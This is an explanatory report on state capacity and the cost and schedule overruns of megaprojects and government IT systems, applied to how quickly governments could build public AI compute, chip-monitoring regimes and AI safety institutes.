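# State capacity for megaprojects and what it implies for governing advanced AI

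## What state capacity is and what advanced AI would ask of it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The term comes from political science and development economics, where researchers use it to explain why some states collect taxes, keep order and run schools while others pass similar laws to little effect. People now also use it in debates about rich countries, especially the United States, where railways and power lines often take many years to build and cost more than similar projects abroad.

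Governments that want to steer advanced AI may run into the same difficulty. They may need their own computing power, a way to know who holds AI chips and who is training large models, and offices whose staff can test those models. They may need all of this within a few years. The record of large public projects is one of the few sources of evidence on how quickly governments can build.

### The parts of state capacity

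*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. The resources a state holds strengthen that link. If two governments pass the same tax law, and one collects most of the money while the other collects little, the first has more capacity in taxation. The definition is counterfactual because capacity depends on the difference between what people do under a policy and what they would have done without it. A ministry does not show capacity by announcing a computing centre that private firms were going to build anyway.

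Lindvall and Teorell consider the most important resources to be revenue, the government's workforce and information. The economists Besley and Persson, whose theory they discuss, instead divide state capacity into fiscal capacity (raising taxes) and legal capacity (the courts, judges and registers that support markets). In *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure*, Liscow (2024) blames the high costs and long timelines of American public works on too few personnel, cumbersome procedures and a lack of tools (good data and coordinated long-term planning).

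For the AI tasks, it helps to separate four parts of state capacity: money, legal authority, skilled staff and coordination. Money buys chips and pays salaries. Legal authority lets officials demand records, enter a site or stop a sale. Skilled staff write the specifications, judge the bids and notice when a contractor is wrong. Coordination means getting several bodies to follow one plan and timetable. A data centre may need land from a city, a grid connection from a utility and funds from a national ministry, and it cannot open until the slowest of them has delivered. Information matters to all four parts; inspectors, for example, cannot visit a building they do not know about.

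A state can be strong in one field and weak in another. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* concludes that "there is no single, unified capacity", because ability varies by function and changes over time. During Covid-19, for example, Peru had 45% more deaths than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, while Mongolia, with almost the same income per head, had 1.4% more. Many countries' responses also failed to match earlier ratings of their preparedness. A general index of government quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular country could, say, inspect data centres.

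### Capacity and political will

When a state doesn't build something, an outside observer can't tell from that alone whether it was unable to or chose not to. Lindvall and Teorell address this by counting only outcomes that the government intends, but they acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare states with very different goals. In practice, the most informative cases are those in which a government has passed the law, approved the funding and put an office in charge. If the project is still finished years late, lack of will is at most part of the reason.

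State capacity and political will are sometimes hard to separate. Legislators can adopt a goal but withhold the means to achieve it, and an agency with a broad mandate and no hiring budget will look incapable when its weakness is the result of their decision. Capacity also depends on past will, since a ministry that stopped employing engineers ten years ago cannot regain an experienced team just by deciding that it wants one.

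Rules that slow building are harder to classify. A law that lets residents sue over a power line delays the line, and legislators may have intended the delay. Lindvall and Teorell observe that in constitutional democracies society's power over the state matches the state's power over society, and that this does not make the state weak. On that view, a slow permit can be a sign that citizens have power over the state. How much of that protection to give up for speed is a question of values, which figures on cost and time can inform but not settle.

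### Megaprojects and three ways of measuring them

Much of the evidence on public building concerns megaprojects. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) describes these as complex projects that usually cost at least a billion dollars, take many years to plan and complete, and involve many public and private parties. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, Olympic Games, national health IT systems and fighter aircraft programmes. Of the three AI tasks, only public computing power is clearly that large. A safety institute has a few hundred staff at most, so evidence from dams applies to it only where the two share a cause of delay, such as slow hiring.

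Three measures recur in this literature, and they answer different questions. Cost overrun compares a project with its own forecast:

cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100%

The estimated and actual costs must both be in constant prices, or inflation will be counted as overrun. The date of the estimate also matters. Estimates tend to rise between a project's first announcement and the signing of contracts, so using a later estimate makes the overrun look smaller. According to Flyvbjerg, nine in ten megaprojects go over budget.

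Unit cost is the cost per thing built, such as a kilometre of track, and involves no forecast. Liscow puts the cost of American urban transit at about $560 million per kilometre, more than two and a half times the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Duration here means the time from the decision to build something until it works. Delay is the part of that time that nobody planned. Liscow gives the typical timeline for an extra-high-voltage power line in the United States as five to 13 years. A line that takes 13 years has no delay if its planners allowed 13.

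An invented example shows how far the measures can come apart. Two countries each build ten kilometres of railway.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $5.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Actual cost | $5.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Cost overrun | 0% | 40% |
| Unit cost | $500 million per km | $210 million per km |
| Planned duration | 12 years | 4 years |
| Actual duration | 12 years | 6 years |

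Northland's line opened on time and on budget, while Southland's transport minister faces an inquiry because its line missed its forecasts. Yet Northland's line cost taxpayers more than twice as much per kilometre and took twice as long to open. Better forecasting would have spared Southland the inquiry, but it would not have opened the line any sooner.

For the AI tasks, how long a project takes usually matters most. An expensive chip register that works in 2028 may be worth more than a cheap one that works in 2033. Cost overruns still matter, partly because a project that runs out of money tends to stop while officials look for more.

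### Three things governments may need to build

Public compute is AI computing power that a government owns, pays for or allocates. The largest installations consist of halls of AI chips, the network that links them, cooling equipment and an electricity supply that can match a town's. They also need a team to buy the hardware, engineers to keep it running, and an office to decide which researchers or agencies get time on it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the model, its data and its code. A government can also rent time from a cloud company, which requires only a budget and a contract. Owning the hardware also requires land, permits and a grid connection. If the site needs a new high-voltage line, that line could easily take longer than everything else, given Liscow's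 figure of five to 13 years.

A monitoring regime is the set of laws, staff, inspections and technical systems that track AI chips and large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and for the biggest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The regime's physical equipment is modest, consisting of secure servers and perhaps tamper-resistant devices attached to chips or installed in data centres. Most of the regime is software and people. Officials need a register of who owns which chips, rules that require firms to report sales and large runs, inspectors who can check the register against the chips actually installed, and lawyers who can penalise false reports. Because chips cross borders, the regime also involves customs services and foreign governments.

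Lindvall and Teorell's account of how states get compliance fits this task well. A person who would rather evade a rule will obey it if

u(comply) > u(evade) − u(punishment)

where *u* is the value that person places on each outcome and the last term is the cost of being punished. Firms will weigh that cost by their chance of being caught. A large fine in the statute book therefore does little if the inspectorate has six people. The state can also add a reward to the left-hand side, for example quicker export licences for firms that register their chips.

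Safety institutes and regulators need the least construction. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, while a regulator can also give orders. Both need offices, secure computers and enough computing power to run tests, but they depend most on machine-learning researchers, security specialists and experts in fields such as biology, whom AI companies also want to hire. A body's strength depends on its legal powers. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements sees only the models that companies agree to show it. A regulator may be able to demand access before release, require changes or forbid the release. A regulator with these powers also needs lawyers, an appeals process and procedures that courts will uphold.

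### The pace of AI

How quickly these bodies must be set up depends on how fast AI is changing. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*AI打工大排行*, 2026). That November the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and the blogger Mowshowitz singled out its result on the index as "a large and important gain" (*Fable 5.2 is the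 New Bazooka*, 2026).

Part of the rise came from changes to the test set-up rather than better models. In the July tests, a second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for competing models. This makes little difference for a government, since anyone who uses the models can use better set-ups too. The index also excludes physical work and projects that require dealing with other people.

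The same tests suggest how much labour a safety institute would face. Mazeika and colleagues had people grade every piece of work, because judging it meant opening specialised files and examining them as a client would. According to 新智元, when the index's developers tried automated graders on newer models, the graders overstated one model's success almost threefold.

Other tests suggest the models are less capable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and the two leading models scored 65% on average against the group's grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

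Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, create a second deadline for regulators. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies from thousands of private machines. Rules aimed at a few companies therefore cover a given level of ability only for roughly as long as the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by taking the top open model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's estimate, from different data, is about 4.4 months. Companies may reach a given score privately well before release, so a regulator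 with access to unreleased models would have more time. A regulator that first sees a new ability when a closed model is released, and takes a year to write a rule, would finish about nine months after the ability became free to download, based on Raschka's 93-day figure.

Forecasts of what comes next have moved quickly. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the event soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 unless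 someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times. The group's methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The group published in haste and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. A forecast that shifts by a year or so within three months is a weak basis for a precise deadline, but it is a good reason to ask what could be ready early.

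The required speed depends on which forecast a government plans for. If the November forecast is right, the government has about a year, which may be enough to rent computing power or assemble a core of expert staff but is far too short to build a new power line. If the same abilities arrive in the mid-2030s, there is time to set up a new agency and build a publicly owned data centre, though perhaps not to finish the slowest power lines. Governments also have some control over the timetable. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but governments could hardly verify compliance with such an agreement without a monitoring regime already in place.

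Railways and dams run late for many reasons, including low initial estimates, too few staff, permits, lawsuits, changes of plan, and agencies waiting for one another. Some of these are specific to land and construction, while others would slow any public body that has to hire people and buy things. Which of them would also affect public compute, a monitoring regime, and a safety institute or regulator?

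## How far large projects run over budget and time

Most of the widely quoted figures on overruns come from one database, which Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have assembled over more than two decades. It holds over 16,000 projects from 136 countries, the oldest from 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Less than 1% met both targets and delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

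The record is less bleak for cost alone. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared estimated and actual costs for 11,011 of the projects and found that 5,596 (51%) cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg's 2014 figure of nine in ten megaprojects going over budget matches an older sample of only transport projects, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002). Nearly half of the newer set is IT projects, and only about 41% of those went over budget, according to Percival, who summarised a related paper in a newsletter on government reform. Every Olympic Games in the database went over budget, as did 97% of nuclear power projects.

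In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) compared forecast and actual costs and benefits for 327 projects, measuring benefits by use in the first year. On average, costs were 53% above forecast and use was 11% below. They were testing the economist Albert Hirschman's 1967 argument that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, which would make low cost estimates less harmful. Hirschman thought that people who knew how hard a project would be might never start it, but that once committed they find ingenious ways to make it pay. His account fitted 22% of the projects, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but carried 90% more traffic.

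### Repeatable and one-off projects

Overruns differ greatly by type of project. In the older transport sample, rail projects cost 44.7% more than estimated on average and roads 20.4% more. Both averages are somewhat lower in the newer, larger sample. Flyvbjerg's team measures overruns from the estimate decision-makers used when they approved the project, a baseline some researchers dispute.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
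|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by how far builders can repeat the same unit. A solar farm is built from many similar panels, so a crew that has installed one has learned how to install the next. Most nuclear plants are closer to one-off designs, so lessons from mistakes on one plant apply less to the next, and a problem in one part is more likely to delay the rest. The four most repeatable types (solar, transmission, wind and pipelines) had a mean overrun of 12%, against 54% for everything else.

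The gap between solar and nuclear is large, but the test of whether modularity explains it is weak. Nobody has a reliable measure of how modular a project is, so the researchers applied the label to the four types with the lowest overruns, which makes their finding that modular projects have low overruns circular. Pipelines, which they count as modular, did only slightly better than roads, which they don't. The solar sample is also small, with 41 projects, so the 2% figure represents a single solar farm. A separate Boston University study of energy projects supports the nuclear figure. It found that the average nuclear plant cost 102.5% more than expected.

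Data centres are not among the 23 project types. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list them as a modular type for which they still need data, so any overrun figure for public compute has to be estimated from other kinds of project. The racks of identical servers resemble a solar farm, but the hall that houses them is a building, and buildings average 58% over budget.

### The fat tail in IT projects

A chip register would be mostly an IT project, and the average cost overrun of 73% for IT projects is misleading because fewer than one project in five accounts for all of it. According to Percival, the 18% of IT projects that ran more than 50% over budget were on average 453% over. If so, the other 82% must have come in roughly a tenth under budget on average.

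Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied how cost overruns are distributed. They collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project came in on budget, while the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The worst case was a small job to customise workflow software, budgeted at $1,500, that cost $425,000.

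A normal distribution would make a result like that practically impossible. The researchers found that a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, fitted the tail much better. Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimated cost, and let m be the threshold at which the tail begins. Among projects beyond the threshold, the probability that the ratio exceeds some value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x > m

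The tail parameter α sets how quickly larger overruns become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If the tail begins at twice the estimate (m = 2), the share of tail projects that cost more than 20 times their estimate is (2/20)^α. That share is one in a hundred when α = 2 and about one in eight when α = 0.92.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Aaen and colleagues, 2025) fits this distribution to all 23 project types and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less. Percival gives IT's α as 0.92.

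The average cost ratio is finite only when α is above 1. The tail projects can be sorted into bands by cost ratio, from m to 2m, from 2m to 4m, and so on. Each step up doubles the ratios but multiplies the share of projects by 1/2^α, so a band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the average as the band below it. With α = 2, the contributions halve at each step and add up to a finite total. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and with α below 1, each adds more than the last, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. When α is above 1, the average ratio within the tail is αm/(α−1).

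| α | Where it comes from | Tail projects beyond ten times the threshold | Average ratio in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | IT projects, 2025 comparison | 1 in 8 | none |
| 1.3 | IT projects, 2022 study | 1 in 20 | 4.3m |
| 2 | Example above | 1 in 100 | 2m |
| 2.63 | Solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, 2026 paper | about 1 in 430 | 1.6m |

The average cost overrun of any finished set of projects is finite, but it doesn't settle as the set grows, because a larger set tends to include a disaster bad enough to raise it again. Published averages for IT projects have moved a lot. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) reported a mean overrun of 27% for 1,471 projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, while the mean was 80% in the 2022 study, which covered about three times as many. The mix of projects also changed, so extreme overruns may not fully explain the increase.

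It is less certain whether "no average" should be taken literally. The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues reports an α of 2.3, but its formula uses an exponent that is larger by one, so the comparable figure is 1.3. At that value, the average exists but the variance does not. The comparable α drops below 1 only if the tail starts between about seven and 19 times the original estimate. The 2026 paper puts α at 0.97 for all 19 less modular types pooled and concludes that such projects in general carry unlimited risk. But more than half of the pooled projects are IT projects, and no other type had an α that low in the 2025 comparison. Nuclear plants, for example, often overrun badly, rather than usually going well and occasionally overrunning ruinously.

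Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that chain reactions between components give software overruns their power-law tail. If the module that stores patients' names changes, every module that reads those names may have to change as well. They simulated projects with 300 components, most with few or no links, one with 25 and one with 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran, and the overrun spread along the links. Over 5,000 runs, the project totals had a power-law tail. This shows that chain reactions can produce such a tail, but not that they do so in practice, because the researchers built in the two heavily connected components and let the first overrun reach 280 times a component's normal cost.

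*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), an earlier study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, found milder overruns. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% were outliers, defined as more than 25% over budget, and the median outlier was 130% over budget and 41% late. These projects had an average budget of $130 million, while the median budget in the 2022 study was about $0.7 million, so the government sample is probably the better guide to something like a chip register. Projects using standard software were also more likely to become outliers than those using bespoke software, which is somewhat at odds with the case for modular building.

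### The US veterans' health record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has an IT project that is now among the extreme overruns. In May 2018 the VA signed a ten-year, $10 billion contract with Cerner for a new electronic health record system. In April 2023 it paused most of the rollout because of technical, performance and safety problems, according to Washington Technology's *VA needs updated cost estimate and rollout schedule for EHR, watchdog says* (2025). Oracle, which bought Cerner in 2022, now holds the contract. In August 2026 the contract's ceiling rose to about $27 billion, according to Will's *'I'm not here to declare victory'* (2026).

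The whole programme costs more than the contract. The department estimates that it will cost $37.2 billion to reach all 170 sites by 2031 and another $19.3 billion to run the system for a further decade, or $56.5 billion in total. Comparing contract values alone, the increase is 170%. One senator called the rise to $37 billion a fourfold increase, but that compares the whole programme with a single contract. If the department meets its 2031 date, the system will have taken 13 years instead of ten, making it about three years late.

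Part of the increase pays for a bigger system. *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel* (Will, 2026) reports that Oracle attributes about $6 billion of the nearly $17 billion increase to deployment and $4 billion to upkeep. Veterans' records have more than tripled, from 8 million to 26.1 million, and Oracle has kept maintenance work that the department had planned to take over. Links to other systems have grown from about 60 to about 190, which makes chain reactions more likely. Because the work has grown and the figures are not in constant prices, the 170% increase is not strictly a cost overrun. Oracle has an interest in this account because one of its executives promised in 2022 that the company would absorb significant overruns above $10 billion, and the promise does not cover work that counts as new.

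The final cost could be even higher. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has waited more than a year for the analysis behind the $56.5 billion estimate. By August 2026 the department had not fully carried out 14 of the GAO's 18 recommendations, several of which concern cost estimates and scheduling. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department still plans to double the pace of the rollout in 2027.

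### How late projects run

Researchers have much less data on delays than on costs, but the available data suggest that delays are common and less extreme than cost overruns. The 2022 study had schedule figures for 962 IT projects. The tail of their delays had an α of 2.3, as defined above, which is high enough for a stable average. In the 2011 sample, one project in six was an extreme case, and those projects averaged 200% over budget but only about 70% over schedule.

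Construction shows a similar gap. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam, puts the average cost overrun for hydroelectric dams at 96% and the average delay at 42%. Only nuclear plants ran significantly later. The energy projects in the Boston University study finished almost two years late on average. Delay and cost are also linked. Flyvbjerg reports that in large construction projects each extra year is associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher.

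An IT project that goes badly wrong seems more likely to cost three times its budget than to take three times as long as planned, which is mildly encouraging for governments that care mainly about speed. But the 2022 study leaves out cancelled projects, which are never finished. In 1996, for example, the British government and the Post Office awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people received their benefits. They abandoned the project in 1999, when it was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget.

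### What the figures leave out

The projects in the database are not a random sample. Flyvbjerg's team takes them from owners' accounts and from public documents such as audits, official reports and academic studies, and rejects interviews and newspaper reports. For the 2022 study, the researchers approached 367 firms, 29 of which agreed to share data, and obtained records of 2,653 federal projects through US freedom of information requests. They argue that organisations with good records are probably better managed than most, so overruns elsewhere are likely to be worse. Audits could instead make overruns look larger than they typically are, since auditors have reason to look hardest at troubled projects. The team found similar results across its different types of source, which makes a large bias from audits less likely.

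Private projects overrun too. The privately financed Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than planned. In the 2022 study, public IT projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times. But the median project in both groups was on or slightly under budget, and the tails of the federal and company data did not differ significantly. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl considered their transport data insufficient to decide whether public or private projects do worse.

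Flyvbjerg found that overruns had stayed high and roughly constant for the 70 years with comparable data, so they are not evidence that governments have become worse at building. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no significant trend among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, though their test could not rule out a slow change. Unit costs may still have risen, since overruns don't measure them. The steady overruns do suggest that forecasters learned little from decades of finished projects, most of which had missed their forecasts in the same direction.

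## Why the first estimates are too low

Researchers offer four main explanations for why forecasts are repeatedly too low, and all four can affect the same project. Optimism bias is sincere underestimation of cost, time or risk. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate underestimation to get a project approved. The selection effect arises because a government that picks projects partly for their low estimated costs will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated, even if its estimates are unbiased on average. Lock-in is commitment to a project before anyone knows what it will cost, so that the project continues when the cost rises.

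### Optimism and deception

The planning fallacy is people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) describe an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish an honours thesis. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. They had no funding to win, and nobody had chosen them for their low estimates, so deceit and selection can't easily explain the result. But the experiment doesn't measure how much optimism adds to the cost of a railway.

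A related bias is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they see. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that a project's plan has the same effect. Managers know that things may go wrong and add a reserve, but the reserve is usually too small. The researchers cite 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco, which cost more than twice their initial estimates to build.

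Strategic misrepresentation requires a motive and knowing more than the funder. A city that wants a tunnel usually knows more about its likely cost than the ministry that will pay for it, and it competes with other cities for the money. Its consultants want to be hired again. A planner interviewed for a study of British transport projects said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

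The Sydney Opera House is the best-known case. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, publicised a budget of A$7 million and had construction start in 1959, before the drawings were complete. He wanted the project far enough along that no successor could stop it. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost A$102 million, about 1,400% over budget. The architect's son later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, the real budget was about A$56 million, and the project exceeded it by roughly 80%.

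Flyvbjerg and colleagues also see deception as a reason why rail projects exceed their budgets by more than road projects do. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, while road agencies receive block grants. In a study of traffic forecasts for 234 projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of rail projects and for no road projects. But competition for grants also strengthens the selection effect, so we can't tell from the gap in cost overruns how much is due to deceit.

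### The selection effect

Flyvbjerg had argued that honest errors would scatter more evenly around zero, so persistent overruns must come from bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this conclusion does not follow.

Suppose a government has ten candidate projects, each of which would truly cost 100. Its estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of ten such estimates lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost:

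average lowest estimate = 100 − 1.54 × 20 ≈ 69

If the government builds the project with the lowest estimate, it expects to pay 69 and pays 100, an overrun of about 45%. No one has been optimistic or dishonest. The government also overestimated some of the other projects, but it never finds out because it doesn't build them.

The overrun grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors:

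| Candidates | Overrun if standard deviation is 10 | Overrun if standard deviation is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 13% |
| 5 | 13% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 23% | 60% |

Real selection is less extreme than in the example because governments weigh benefits as well as costs and usually build more than one project. Choosing the three lowest estimates out of ten reduces the overrun from 45% to about 27%. True costs also differ between projects, so some low estimates reflect costs that really are low.

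Eliasson and Fosgerau tested a more realistic version on 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects had an average cost overrun of about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%. In 21 studies of real projects, average overruns ranged from zero to 50%.

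The simulation shows that selection could account for overruns of the usual size, but not that it does. Nobody can observe the true costs of rejected projects, so the real size of the errors is unknown. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate misrepresentation also occurs, but argue that overruns alone do not prove it.

A government will probably build only one chip register, but it will still choose among bidders and designs. If it favours the firm that promises the earliest delivery, it will tend to pick one that has underestimated the work. A firm may also bid low on purpose, expecting to overcharge for later changes.

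### Lock-in and the choice of baseline

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) provides the best evidence on when costs rise. Sweden revises its twelve-year transport plan every four years. Projects normally move from early planning to late planning to ready for construction, and the government must approve each move. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, followed 292 investments, some still unfinished, from when they first entered the plan.

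Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning. By the time projects were ready to start, estimates had risen by almost 60% on average since the first plan. After the go-ahead, costs rose by only 7% on average. These figures are adjusted using a construction price index that has risen faster than general inflation, so they understate the increase in real terms.

The size of an overrun therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A project that followed these averages would be estimated at 100 in the first plan and about 160 at the go-ahead, and would finish at about 171. Its overrun would be 71% measured from the first plan but only 7% from the go-ahead. In a partly overlapping set of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the average overrun was 11% against the last national plan before the go-ahead and 4% against the go-ahead estimate. Chapman found a typical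 overrun of 2.7% in Swedish road and rail projects and questions whether optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. But that overrun is also measured against late estimates, so it doesn't rule out bias in the early ones.

The go-ahead is a poor baseline because the government has generally decided to build by then. Each revision of the plan usually drops a few projects at most, and often none. Eliasson concludes that the effective decision comes when a project first enters the plan. At that point, officials may not yet know the soil conditions or the final design.

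Lock-in also pushes costs up. Once cancellation is unlikely, project managers have less reason to look for a cheaper design. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can hold out for additions, such as a higher design standard. The gradual growth from such additions is called scope creep. Some of the Swedish increase therefore paid for bigger or better projects. Nobody can say how much, because the planning documents rarely put a price on each change.

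Cost estimates for half of the projects rose by 20% or less before the projects were ready to start, and a minority with very large increases pulled up the average. The most common change was close to zero, which suggests that early estimates reflect the most likely cost rather than the average cost. A hypothetical project with an 80% chance of costing 100 and a 20% chance of costing 300 has a most likely cost of 100 but an average cost of 140. A planner who honestly reports the most likely cost for many such projects will see an average overrun of 40%.

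### Flyvbjerg and his critics

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) argues that explaining underestimation as either error or lying is a false dichotomy that doesn't fit how governments procure large projects. It also objects to the baseline, sample and account of causes in Flyvbjerg's 2002 transport study. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) answers each point.

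Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget at contracting, because an earlier baseline may inflate the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but that a study of whether decision-makers were well informed must use the budget they saw when they decided. They add that the real decision often comes years before the formal one, and that when it does, their figures understate the overrun. On this point they largely agree with Eliasson.

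Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeat that their sample probably understates overruns, and they report similar results from later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects. The critics had cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which found that most transport projects finished close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the study assumed no early overruns for the 68% of projects without early cost data and removed 56 outliers from a dataset of 542 projects.

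The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasise changes of scope and complexity. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that these raise costs but consider them intermediate causes. They argue that planners know scope tends to grow, yet underestimate the growth on project after project because of psychological or political bias. They also say that they always regarded delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

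Their strongest evidence comes from interviews with planners who admitted adjusting forecasts. Their statistical argument is weaker because they repeat the claim that honest errors would be close to symmetrical, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had refuted five years earlier. The idea of a root cause is also hard to test, since almost any surprise can count as something planners should have allowed for.

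### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting avoids having to settle which bias is at work. Instead of adding up the steps in a project's own plan, the forecaster looks at how similar finished projects turned out. The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to be relevant.
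2. Find the spread of their outcomes, such as how far each one ran over its planned time.
3. Estimate where the new project would fall within that spread.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves.

The last step uses the formula

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

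In the 2009 paper's example, planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion.

Now take an invented monitoring system for AI chips that its planners expect to finish in 36 months. If the reference class is public-sector IT projects, which typically take 24% longer than planned, the forecast is

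36 × 1.24 ≈ 45 months

This forecast gives the planners' own judgement no weight (*r* = 0). If their past estimates had shown some skill, with an *r* of 0.25, the forecast would be about 42 months. The project could take longer than either forecast, because many projects in the class ran later than the typical one. The class is also an imperfect match, since the register's software resembles other government IT but inspections and cooperation with foreign customs services do not. Passing the necessary law would add more time.

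Governments usually apply a simpler version, adding a percentage to the estimate, known as an uplift, that depends on how much risk of overrun they accept. British guidance in the 2000s added 15% to road estimates for a 50% risk of overrun and 32% for a 20% risk. For rail, the uplift at 50% risk was 40%. The first practical use was in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism. A comparison with 46 rail projects suggested a budget of £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun, or £400 million for a 20% risk.

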